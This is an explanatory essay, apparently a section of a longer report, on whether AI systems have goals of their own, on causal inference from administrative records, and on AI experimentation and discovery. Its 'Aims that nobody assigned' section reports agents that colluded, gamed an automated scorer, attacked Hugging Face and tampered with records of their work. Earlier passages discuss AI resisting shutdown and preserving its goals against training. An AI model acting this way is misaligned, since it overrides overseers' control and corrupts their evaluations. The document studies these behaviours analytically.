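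The output of language models has been described as "purpose-structured". The models learned from text by people who had goals, so their output resembles purposeful writing. Further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable.

The point about mistakes is outdated, because models that reason step by step now often catch their own errors. But a thermostat also corrects errors, and the argument depends instead on the claim that a goal belongs to a system only if the system's own continued existence is at stake.

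Barandiaran and Almendros interpret "existence" broadly. A person's habits can also sustain one another and make up an identity, and that identity sets its own standards. They use themselves as an example of philosophers who struggle to get a sentence right because of who they take themselves to be, not because they would otherwise starve. This raises the possibility of an artificial system whose activity kept rebuilding its own habits. A language model with fixed weights isn't such a system, but a model that keeps learning from what it does is harder to rule out.

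Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, draws on Aristotle to reach a similar conclusion. Aristotle held that natural things have a source of change within themselves. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is. A bed can burn, but only because it is made of wood, and its function as something to sleep on comes from the people who make and use it. Fourie argues that the ends of AI systems likewise come from design, training and deployment. These ends may conflict, since the people who train a model and the institution that uses it can impose different ones.

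A system with only assigned goals can still behave as if it wanted to survive. Aristotle called something hypothetically necessary if a given end requires it, as a house requires building materials. Similarly, a system with a long task may need to stay switched on and acquire resources. So an AI system that resists being turned off may only be pursuing its assigned goal, and its resistance doesn't show that it has a purpose of its own. For the same reason, proving that machines have no purposes of their own would not guarantee that they are safe.

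However, a goal's outside origin may not be enough to stop it from being the system's own. People also get many of their purposes from genes, parents and schools, and they usually regard those purposes as their own. Defenders of the biological view can answer that a person had a life to preserve before anyone taught her anything. But the word "imposed" also doesn't fit learned aims well. If training produces an aim that neither the designers nor the users wanted, it was imposed only in the sense that the training caused it.

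### Goals without life

Functional theories define a goal by what it does inside a system. Roughly, a state is a goal if it combines with information about the world to produce actions that would bring about some outcome, and if the system tries something else when those actions fail. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and reads that it will rain takes an umbrella. A thermostat uses feedback but does not meet this definition, because it has no other way to warm a room if the boiler breaks.

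Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models can easily count as agents on views of this kind, but they think these views are too liberal. They point out that reaching for a bicycle is an action but being blown towards it by the wind is not. A functionalist can agree, because the wind moves a person without involving any of their goals. The example therefore doesn't show that goals need a living body.

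van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, look for a definition of agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. They hold that an agent's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned as an individual, what it is able to do and what its surroundings allow, and that its actions and goals change these in turn. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables qualifies. A Mars rover doesn't, because people decide whether and how it will explore. Single-celled organisms seem not to qualify either, since their reactions depend on the kind of organism they are and not on individual experience. Jaeger and colleagues, by contrast, treat the bacterium as a basic example of an agent.

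Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that language models at the time were not yet agents by this standard. They suggested that developers could build an agent by combining a model with an architecture for simulated characters and with modules like those of Coscientist, an AI system for running experiments. On their view, whether an AI system is an agent depends on how developers build it.

Some researchers already build systems that choose their own goals. Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Life*, call a system autotelic if it can learn to represent, generate, select and pursue its own goals. For example, designers can reward a program for finding things it did not predict and let it choose what to explore. Some language models also grade their own answers and then train on the best ones. Nisioti and colleagues note that many people think digital agents cannot sustain themselves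 by managing their own energy and matter. They avoid the metaphysical question and treat properties such as autonomy as dependent on the observer.

Jaeger and colleagues would say that a designer still chose the reward for surprise. A functionalist would reply that evolution made children curious, yet their interests are still their own. The two sides disagree about whether anything other than staying alive could make a goal matter to the system that has it, but they could still agree about how all of these systems work.

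A system's preferences are easier to measure. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then fitted a scale to the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

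where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If a model answered at random, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the scale would fit badly. It fitted larger models better than smaller ones, so their choices were more consistent. Some of the preferences were ones that no developer is likely to have wanted. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others.

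*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) later found that models' answers to survey questions about cultural values changed with the way the questions were presented, which is a reason for caution about such measurements. A preference that appears only in one format is weak evidence of a goal. Even a stable preference between imagined outcomes may have little effect on what a system does when it has a task to complete. Stable preferences that did guide action would be good evidence, on a functional theory, that a system has goals of its own, but on the biological theory they would be no evidence, because they don't show that the system has a stake in the outcome.

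### Aims that nobody assigned

Evidence from agents at work reveals more about learned aims. In July 2026 OpenAI tested whether AI agents could break into software through specified security flaws. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work separately. Many of them looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks.

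No one had told the agents to fool the scorer. The simplest explanation is that they had learned an aim such as "get a passing score", which usually led to the same behaviour as the assigned aim but led to different behaviour when the task was impossible. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training was supposed to reward. Training may also have rewarded passing scores directly, in which case the agents had learned to do what they were trained to do. METR has called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

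The episode provides much less evidence about whether the agents had purposes of their own. Some agents deliberately ended their runs so that others could learn about the scorer, which would be unexpected if each agent's basic goal were to keep itself going. The agents also tampered with records of their work, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to the version of the report on LessWrong. In a wider review, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

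A model would be harder to classify if it worked out how its behaviour in training might change its goals, and then behaved so as to protect the goals it believed its developers wanted. It might have learned the aim of preserving its assigned aims, though the same reasoning could equally preserve bad goals. A functionalist might take this as a sign that the goals are the model's own, while Jaeger and colleagues would ask what the model stands to lose.

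An office that uses a language model to draft rulings can test for learned aims without settling that dispute. It can give the model appeals in which the law supports one outcome but officials have usually chosen the opposite, and check which outcome the drafts reach. If the drafts match the officials' usual decisions, the model has learned to seek approval rather than apply the law, whether or not it cares about either.

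## Why can past records not settle what causes what, and when can they?

Step 4 of the argument is that records do not show what causes what. This matters to a public authority because it acts on people as well as making predictions about them. An employment office can guess who will find work from the kinds of people who usually do. But to decide whether to send more people on a training course, it needs to know how the course affects their chances of finding work.

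Suppose the office has files on 1,000 jobseekers, half of whom attended the course. Of those who attended, 62% found work, compared with 38% of those who did not. At least two models fit these invented numbers.

In model A, the course causes the gap. Whether people attend is unrelated to their job prospects before the course, and anyone has a 62% chance of finding work with the course and 38% without it.

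In model B, the course has no effect on whether people find work. Half of all jobseekers are motivated, and 80% of them attend the course, compared with 20% of the unmotivated. Whether or not they attend, 70% of motivated jobseekers find work, compared with 30% of unmotivated ones.

| Model B | Attended | Of these, found work | Stayed away | Of these, found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated (500) | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
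| Others (500) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 310 (62%) | 500 | 190 (38%) |

If the office never recorded motivation, it sees only the bottom row, which is also what model A predicts. But if it sent everyone on the course, 620 people would find work under model A and 500 under model B, the same number as before. A million more files of the same kind would not help the office choose between the models, because both predict the same percentages in those files too. A predictor that gives attenders a 62% chance of finding work is equally accurate under either model, as long as nobody changes who attends.

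### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these into three levels.

Questions at the first level are about seeing, such as how likely someone is to find work given that she attended. The answer is a probability, written P(y | x), of the same kind that a predictor estimates.

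The second level concerns the effects of actions, such as how likely someone would be to find work if the office sent her on the course. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets the variable to x instead of observing that it is x. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a garden sprinkler whose use depends on the season. A farmer who sees that the sprinkler is on learns something about the season, and so about the chance of rain. If he turns it on himself, he learns nothing about either, because the season no longer affects whether it runs. In model B, motivation normally determines who attends, but not once the office sends everyone. So although P(work | course) is 62% under both models, P(work | do(course)) is 62% under A and 50% under B.

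A drug can even be associated with higher survival in past records when giving it to everyone would lower survival. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this example. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But 25% would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody.

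The third level is about imagining what would have happened otherwise. For example, would a woman who attended the course and found work have found it anyway? Even a perfect experiment may not answer this. Suppose a trial confirmed that 62 in 100 people find work with the course and 38 in 100 without it. The course might help 24 people in every 100 and harm nobody, in which case the chance that she found work because of it is 24 in 62, or about 39%. Or it might help 62 people who would otherwise have failed and prevent the other 38 from finding work they would otherwise have found, in which case she certainly found work because of it. Both possibilities would produce the same trial results. Courts ask questions of this kind when they decide whether a defendant caused an injury.

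### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues state the gap between the levels as a theorem about structural causal models. These models contain background variables, which nobody observes, and observed variables, such as attendance and work. Each combination of background values has a probability. A rule sets each observed variable's value from the background variables and other observed ones. An intervention replaces a rule with a constant. The theorem assumes that no variable influences itself, even through other variables, and very little else.

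A higher level collapses to a lower one if every model that matches the true model, M\*, on everything at the lower level also matches it on everything at the higher level. If doing collapsed to seeing, for example, anyone who knew all the observed frequencies could work out the effect of every intervention. By the causal hierarchy theorem, the models in which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so the three levels almost always stay distinct.

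"Almost always" here means that if someone drew a causal model at random from any smooth probability distribution over models, the chance of getting one with a collapse would be exactly zero. A collapse is still possible, just as a dart lands on some exact point even though its chance of hitting any given point is zero. For instance, if a model leaves nothing to chance, experiments settle every question at the third level.

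All the exceptions concern the move from doing to imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues show that there are no exceptions for the move from seeing to doing, which step 4 is about. For every model, there is another that produces the same observational data but gives some intervention a different effect. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that this also holds for infinitely many variables.

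The theorem holds because the data show how often each combination of values occurs, but not which rules produced it. If attendance and work go together, one can always construct a rival model in which a hidden variable sets both, matching the frequencies in the data, and neither affects the other. Model B is one such model. If two variables don't go together, a rival model can contain an effect that doesn't show in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of all patients receive a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. The treatment may do nothing. Or it may be that all the untreated patients who failed to recover would have recovered with it, in which case treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

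Observational records can still rule out some results of an intervention, and the theorem does not deny this. In the office's files, 310 people attended and found work, and 190 attended and did not. Presumably both groups would have the same results if everyone else attended too. Sending everyone would therefore lead to between 310 and 810 jobs, a wide range that depends on how many of the 500 people who had stayed away would find work.

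The theorem applies to officials as much as to programs. But officials usually know things that aren't in the files, for example that motivated people are more likely to turn up, so many of them would suspect model B.

### What changes once the office records motivation

Suppose the office does record motivation, which we can call u. It can then use the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u).

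This formula averages the success rates within each group, weighted by the groups' shares of all jobseekers. Under model B, it gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 50%, with the course. It also gives 50% without the course, because each group's success rate is the same with or without the course. The original 62% came from weighting the groups by their shares of the attenders, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2. Under model A, the formula would give 62% with the course and 38% without it. So the fuller files are enough to distinguish the two models, provided that two assumptions hold.

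One assumption is that no unrecorded cause affects both attendance and work. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call this unconfoundedness. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, attendance has to be as good as random. The records can't confirm this. If the attenders in each group were in worse health than the others, and the course helped them just enough to make up for it, the table would look the same as if the course had no effect. Pearl points out that in a simple case like this one, the data can neither support nor refute the assumptions behind the formula.

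The other assumption, overlap, is that both choices occur in every group. If all the motivated people had attended and nobody else had, the files would contain no motivated people who stayed away, so the success rate the formula uses for them couldn't be calculated. An office can check its files for overlap. If it has always asked for proof of rent, there is no overlap, and its files can't show what would happen if it stopped asking. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the relevant combinations never occur, no learner that only observes can reduce its worst-case error about interventions to zero, however much data it has. Experiments that create the missing combinations can reduce that error to zero.

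The office also has to be careful about what it adjusts for. If it measured motivation after the course, the course might have raised it, and comparing people with equal motivation would then hide part of the course's benefit.

The adjustment formula is one way to identify an effect. An effect is identified if every model that fits both the records and the assumptions gives the same value for it. Analysts often express their assumptions as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Bareinboim and colleagues show that observational data identify the effect of every intervention if no two variables in the diagram share a hidden cause, but they add that most real situations violate this condition. An effect may still be identifiable when some variables share a hidden cause, and Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for finding out whether it is.

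When analysts can't rule out a hidden cause, they can ask how strong it would have to be to explain away the result. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) offers a way for readers to do this with published studies. The assumption that there is no hidden cause remains untestable, but people can debate whether one that strong is plausible.

### Checking the method against a trial

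The jobseeker example resembles a real case in economics. In the 1970s, an American programme called National Supported Work offered up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former offenders and women on welfare. It chose participants at random from a pool of candidates, so comparing them with the candidates who weren't chosen showed the effect of the training. In the data that the economist Robert LaLonde used, the training raised men's earnings in 1978 by about $886.

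As Imbens and Xu recount, LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and applied the standard statistical adjustments of the time. Many of the results were far from the trial's, and he often estimated that training had greatly reduced earnings. The men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 on average in 1975, depending on the survey, while the men in the trial had earned about $3,000. According to *Labour by Design* (2022), the usual statistical checks did not help him tell which estimates were closest to the truth.

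In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much closer to the trial result, using a subset of the men with longer earnings records. They dealt with the lack of overlap by comparing the trainees only with similar people from the surveys. Imbens and Xu find that modern methods mostly agree with one another once there is overlap. But they also ran placebo tests, which check whether training appears to affect something it could not have affected, such as earnings before it began. These tests generally counted against unconfoundedness, so the agreement between methods doesn't show that the estimates are right. Imbens and Xu conclude that such methods can sometimes reproduce the results of a trial.

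Imbens and Xu add that researchers now have better tools for judging when the methods are likely to succeed. An office with no trial to check against can still run placebo tests on its own records and work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn its estimate. A failed placebo test is a good reason to distrust the estimate, although a passed one doesn't prove it right.

### Records that already contain experiments

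Randomisation removes the need to assume that there are no hidden causes. If a coin toss decides who attends a course, motivated people and people in poor health are equally likely to end up in either group, whether or not anyone recorded their motivation or health. The results of past trials are also historical data. According to *Randomized Experiments with Ambiguous Record Linkage* (2026), researchers often take the outcomes of experiments from administrative files, such as earnings from tax records. An office that once allocated course places by lottery may therefore already have the data needed to estimate the course's effect.

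Trials are often small, but adding large observational studies to them does not improve the estimate if analysts know nothing about the bias in those studies. Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* that this holds however many studies are added. They propose running similar studies of something known to have no effect, so that any apparent effect reveals the bias.

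Wu and colleagues tested this on a trial in Atlanta that sent households a letter comparing their water use with other people's. The full trial put the effect on water use at −0.48. A hundredth of the data gave −1.40, with an interval so wide (−4.89 to 2.08) that the estimate is almost useless. They then made the remaining data artificially biased, added the studies of a dummy treatment, and got −0.58, with an interval from −0.90 to −0.27. But they built the dummy studies to have the same bias as the others, and a real office would have to argue that this was true of its own studies.

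In a natural experiment, something other than a researcher changes who gets a treatment, for reasons unrelated to people's prospects. Suppose the office could afford to post only 500 invitations to the course and drew the names by lot. Of those invited, 60% attend, against 40% of the rest. Under model A, 52.4% of the invited people and 47.6% of the others find work. Dividing the 4.8-point gap by the 20-point difference in attendance gives 24 points, which is the effect of the course. Under model B, 50% of both groups find work, so the estimate is zero. The office doesn't need records of motivation, but it must assume that the invitation affects people's chances of finding work only by getting them to attend. If the invitation also prompted some people to look harder for a job, the estimate would be too high. And if the course helps some people more than others, the result may apply only to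 those whose attendance depended on the invitation.

Analysts can also look for relations that stay the same across different settings. In a second office, for example, 60% of motivated people might attend, against 40% of the rest. Under model A, the gap between attenders and others would still be 24 points. Under model B, it would shrink to 8 points, because motivation has less to do with who attends. A smaller gap would count against model A if the course and the local job market are the same in both places. A stable gap would be weaker evidence for model A, since motivated people might attend at the same rates in both offices.

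So step 4 is true of observational data without assumptions, but not of all historical data. Some historical data come from experiments, and even observational data can identify an effect when the right assumptions hold. It is hard for an authority to know whether those assumptions hold for its own records.

### Two hospitals with the same data

It can be difficult to work out what causes what from medical records. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) ask whether comparing hospitals can show that a disease works in the same way at each of them. In their example, which uses simplified numbers, a computer flags patients who seem to have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Among flagged patients, 67.6% die at the first hospital and 77.3% at the second, a gap of 9.6 percentage points before rounding.

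One explanation is that the hospitals have different patients. In this case, sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals but more common at the second, and the flag is wrong for 10% of patients, so a larger share of the patients flagged at the second hospital have sepsis. The other explanation is that the flag is always right and that patients in the same condition are more likely to die at the second hospital. Both explanations produce identical records. About 340 flagged patients from each hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but no number of patients would show which explanation is correct. This matters when deciding where to send a patient, because moving a high-risk patient to the second hospital would raise the risk of death by 9.6 points under the second explanation and not at all under the first.

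Knowledge from outside the records can help. Assuming the flag makes both kinds of error equally often, and at the same rate in both hospitals, Shahin and colleagues calculate that different patients can explain the gap only if the error rate is at least about 6%. A hospital that knew its flag's error rate was lower could rule out that explanation.

Real records also have gaps, because a test result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, so researchers can't tell from the records what the results would have been for everyone else. Testing every patient solves this problem and, under some further conditions, also lets researchers tell whether the disease works the same way at both hospitals. Fraud records have a similar gap, because only reviewed requests have a recorded outcome. DWP helps to fill it by sending randomly chosen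 requests to its officials.

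## Can a system trained only on records learn to act on causes and find new knowledge?

An employment office that can't tell from its files whether a training course works can find out by assigning places by lottery. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people can take this kind of step and AI cannot. They say people form theories about what might be true and use them to decide which experiments to run, while AI is backward-looking because it predicts from existing data.

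Felin and Holweg mainly have language models in mind. Suppose someone in 1633 had trained one on everything written up to then. Nearly all of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would repeat that view and describe Galileo's as a delusion. Felin and Holweg think that such a model gets something right only because people have written the true claim more often than the false one.

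### Believing more than the evidence supports

A common view of rationality is that people should believe things as strongly as the evidence warrants. Felin and Holweg call a mismatch between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry. Psychologists usually treat these mismatches as faults, such as confirmation bias. Felin and Holweg think new knowledge also comes from them, because someone who believes something without good evidence has a reason to produce some.

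Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that human flight was impossible because no flying bird weighed more than about 50 pounds and the heaviest struggled to take off. The physicist Lord Kelvin also thought it was impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's attempt failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

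The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had compared the weights of birds, but the Wrights watched how birds positioned their wings when they banked and turned. They built a wind tunnel, tested wings of various shapes in it and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift.

This story is a better argument for experimenting than for believing things against the evidence. Someone who looked at the record and gave flight a 5% chance could still have thought a wind tunnel worth the money. The Wrights also relied heavily on records, including reports of earlier attempts requested from the Smithsonian. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the unlikely belief turned out to be right, and that such beliefs are hard to tell from delusions beforehand. An office that funded every programme its staff believed in against the evidence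 would waste a lot of money. So AI may not need stubborn beliefs to make discoveries, as long as it can choose useful experiments and learn from them.

roscohunter's *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, a reply on a personal website from 2024, makes two objections. One is that a language model will adopt contrarian views if the prompt asks for them. When told to play a creative scientist, for instance, a model suggested that tables might have some rudimentary awareness. This is a weak objection, since saying so on request doesn't lead the model to test anything. The other is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and a model that can learn to predict the next word might also learn to predict the next action.

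### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already tested something close to that second idea. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), they ask whether someone could become a scientist just by reading a textbook of past experiments.

They built small simulated worlds with five variables, A to E, and changed which variables influenced which in every round. In each world, an expert program first set every variable in turn and observed how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used its findings to choose the best action. The learning agent never acted during training. It learned to predict the expert's next move only from records of the expert at work.

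The training records left out every world in which D influenced E, even indirectly. In the remaining worlds, the two could still rise and fall together because of a shared cause. Lampinen and colleagues then put the agent in worlds where E depended most strongly on D, let it run its own experiments and asked it to maximise E. It earned close to the highest possible reward.

The agent's choices matched the expert's best strategy more closely than they matched cruder strategies that might have earned some of that reward, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest E so far or going by correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

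The agent learned a method from the records but got its facts about each new world from its own experiments, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem that observational data alone cannot determine the effects of interventions. In follow-up tests, an agent that could only observe the new world failed. The training records were also unusually good, since they showed an expert's experiments in a tiny world where there was time to test everything.

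Lampinen and colleagues found some of the same ability in Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. Given a few examples of experiments with explanations, it could apply the approach to new cases.

### What coping with change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that in a certain kind of problem, a system must know what causes what to cope with new conditions and can't rely on shortcuts instead.

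In their setting, an agent sees some facts about its surroundings and makes a decision. The result has a value, called its utility, which depends on the decision and the surroundings. The decision doesn't change the surroundings. Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where everyone has received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't learn by trial and error on the new ward.

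Richens and Everitt model each such change as an intervention σ, or as a random mixture of interventions. The agent's regret is the difference between the average utility it achieves and the average utility of the best possible policy. A regret bound δ means that, for every σ,

E[U | agent's policy, σ] ≥ E[U | best policy, σ] − δ.

They prove that if an agent meets this bound for all such changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. If δ is zero, the model is exact. When δ is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for "almost all" problems of this kind, in much the same sense as the hierarchy theorem, and it assumes that the best decision depends on how the surroundings behave.

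The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor has to choose between admitting patients and sending them home. Admitting is one point better if a patient has an infection and one point worse if not. An outsider wants to know q, the chance of infection after the treatment, but can only ask the doctor what she would do in various imaginary wards. In one of them, each patient has an infection for certain with probability p, and has otherwise received the treatment. The average advantage of admitting is then

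p + (1 − p)(2q − 1).

As p rises, admitting looks better. If the doctor always decides as well as possible and switches to admitting when p reaches one third, the advantage must be zero at that point, so q is 25%. The outsider has learned what the treatment does just from hearing "admit" or "send home". Richens and Everitt show that an outsider who asks enough questions of this kind can work out the whole causal model.

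Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They assume that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that the rules stay fixed and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, and on each one it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An outsider can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

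√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if an agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, an outsider can estimate a 50% probability to within 10 percentage points.

In this proof the outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals. A repair robot, for example, might be asked to either fix a machine or fetch an engineer. If the robot is good at its job, it will probably start on the task more likely to succeed, so the outsider can narrow down the probabilities by observing many such choices. The method doesn't work on an agent that pursues only immediate results. Such an agent may know which action is best without knowing how likely any outcome is, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices need not reveal any model.

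Both theorems show that the agent's behaviour contains enough information for someone to extract a model from it, but not that the agent stores the model in any readable form. Experiments can sometimes find a model inside a system. Richens and Everitt describe a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and represented the state of the board internally. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for boards unlike any in the training data.

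Felin and Holweg could welcome these theorems, which imply that coping with change requires causal knowledge. But a system that does cope with change can't be merely repeating word patterns, at least in the areas where it copes.

Neither theorem gives reason to expect that training will produce such a system. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't identify the causal model, no agent can learn it from them. If an employment office's files never record motivation, a system trained on them can't learn what would happen if everyone took the course, however large the reward for getting it right. The first theorem also assumes that the system succeeds under a very wide range of changes, so a system that has coped with one or two may have only a partial model.

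### Practice on simulated worlds

Developers can give a system practice at causal questions by inventing worlds where they know the answers. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) describe the method in *Causal Foundation Models*. A program draws a random causal model, uses it to produce observational records, and calculates the true effect of a treatment from the model's rules. A neural network then has to estimate that effect from the records alone. After training it on many such worlds, the developers freeze the network. A user can then give it real records and get an estimate, with a range of uncertainty, without further training.

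In tests by Stith and colleagues, these models matched or outperformed leading methods that analysts must fit to each problem separately. They are also much faster, which might appeal to offices without statisticians.

However, like the adjustment formula, the most common versions still need unconfoundedness (no unrecorded cause of both treatment and outcome) and overlap. They also assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which would be false if people who finished a training course competed for the same few jobs.

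The network's answer also depends on which simulated worlds its developers chose. The files of the office's 1,000 jobseekers fit both a course that raises the chance of finding work by 24 percentage points and a course that does nothing. If the simulator never produced hidden causes, the network would estimate 24 points. If it produced both kinds of world equally often, the network's average estimate would be about 12, which is wrong in either case. Collecting more files wouldn't help. The network could report a wide range of uncertainty, but only if its developers had included both kinds of world.

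### Are language models causal parrots?

Language models learn about causes mainly from what people have written. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that the models only repeat what they have read about causes. Text contains causal statements, such as that smoking causes cancer, and a model that has learned the patterns in these statements can answer causal questions correctly by reciting them. The researchers also found that the models of the time were not very good even at reciting.

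Reciting known findings is useful, and people do it too. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer haven't run a study, and an official who remembers what past trials found is better prepared than one who doesn't. A system that can only recite falls short when nobody has written down the answer.

Language models did badly on early tests of such questions. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes a test that gave 17 models a list of correlations and asked what they could conclude about causes. The models did little better than guessing. Those with extra training on the task did well until someone renamed the variables or reworded the question. These results date from 2023 and 2024, and the models only had to answer questions.

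*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models and let them run experiments. In the easier part, the question names the comparison to make, for example whether changing one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of the simplest questions right in at least one version of the set-up.

In the harder part, something has gone wrong in a simulated greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward, and the model has 15 experiments to diagnose the problem and recommend a fix. There are about 25 controls, and their effects are random, so a model can't succeed by reciting what it has read about greenhouses. To pass, it must recommend a fix that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes.

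OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of these worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best in the easier part but almost never passed here, so the ability to answer well-posed causal questions evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to work out which questions to ask.

Chen and colleagues also found where the models went wrong. The two GPT-6 models usually tested a control that mattered, and in the right direction, but only about half of their runs tried a fix that worked. The models tended to miss the right dose or a second control. Poor note-taking caused some of the failures, since Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56% when it could see its whole history instead of just its own notes.

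No model found a working fix in more than 6% of the worlds with two independent causes, or in more than 6% of those where a treatment helped one group and harmed another. This is discouraging for social policy, where both situations are common.

A simple script found a working fix in 51% of worlds, compared with 53% for Astra, the best model. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them in turn. Fixes counted whether or not the explanation was right, and the script explained little. So correlations from records can be a good guide to what to test, even though they don't show what causes what. The script had no theory of greenhouses, which is some evidence against the view that useful experiments have to come from a theory.

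Felin and Holweg might reply that a list of 25 controls leaves out the hard part, which is thinking of the possibilities. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to this in social science in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They asked 25 language models and 73 scholars to predict which features of academic papers go with discussing racial or gender inequality, and to propose theories that would explain the patterns. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the models averaged 0.62 on the main patterns for gender and the scholars averaged 0.58, with no real difference for race. Independent judges who didn't know the source rated the models' theories more highly. But the models' theories were also more elaborate, and the extra detail didn't improve their predictions.

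The scholars' ideas varied more than the models' did. When Li and colleagues combined each group's predictions, the scholars beat the models on the main patterns for race, by 0.58 to 0.48. This gives some support to Felin and Holweg, who think progress depends on people holding different beliefs. If every office consulted similar models, they might all overlook the same possibility. But the study measured only how well theories predicted correlations, so it can't show whose theories were right about causes.

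### New knowledge in mathematics

Mathematics in 2026 shows that current AI can produce new knowledge other than by random flukes, contrary to Felin and Holweg's broader claim that language models can't.

The determinant and the permanent are two calculations on square tables of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same principle, with many more terms. Mathematicians know fast ways to calculate the determinant but had never found one for the permanent. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there isn't one, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains. More exactly, he conjectured that any method using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Specialists write this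 as VP ≠ VNP.

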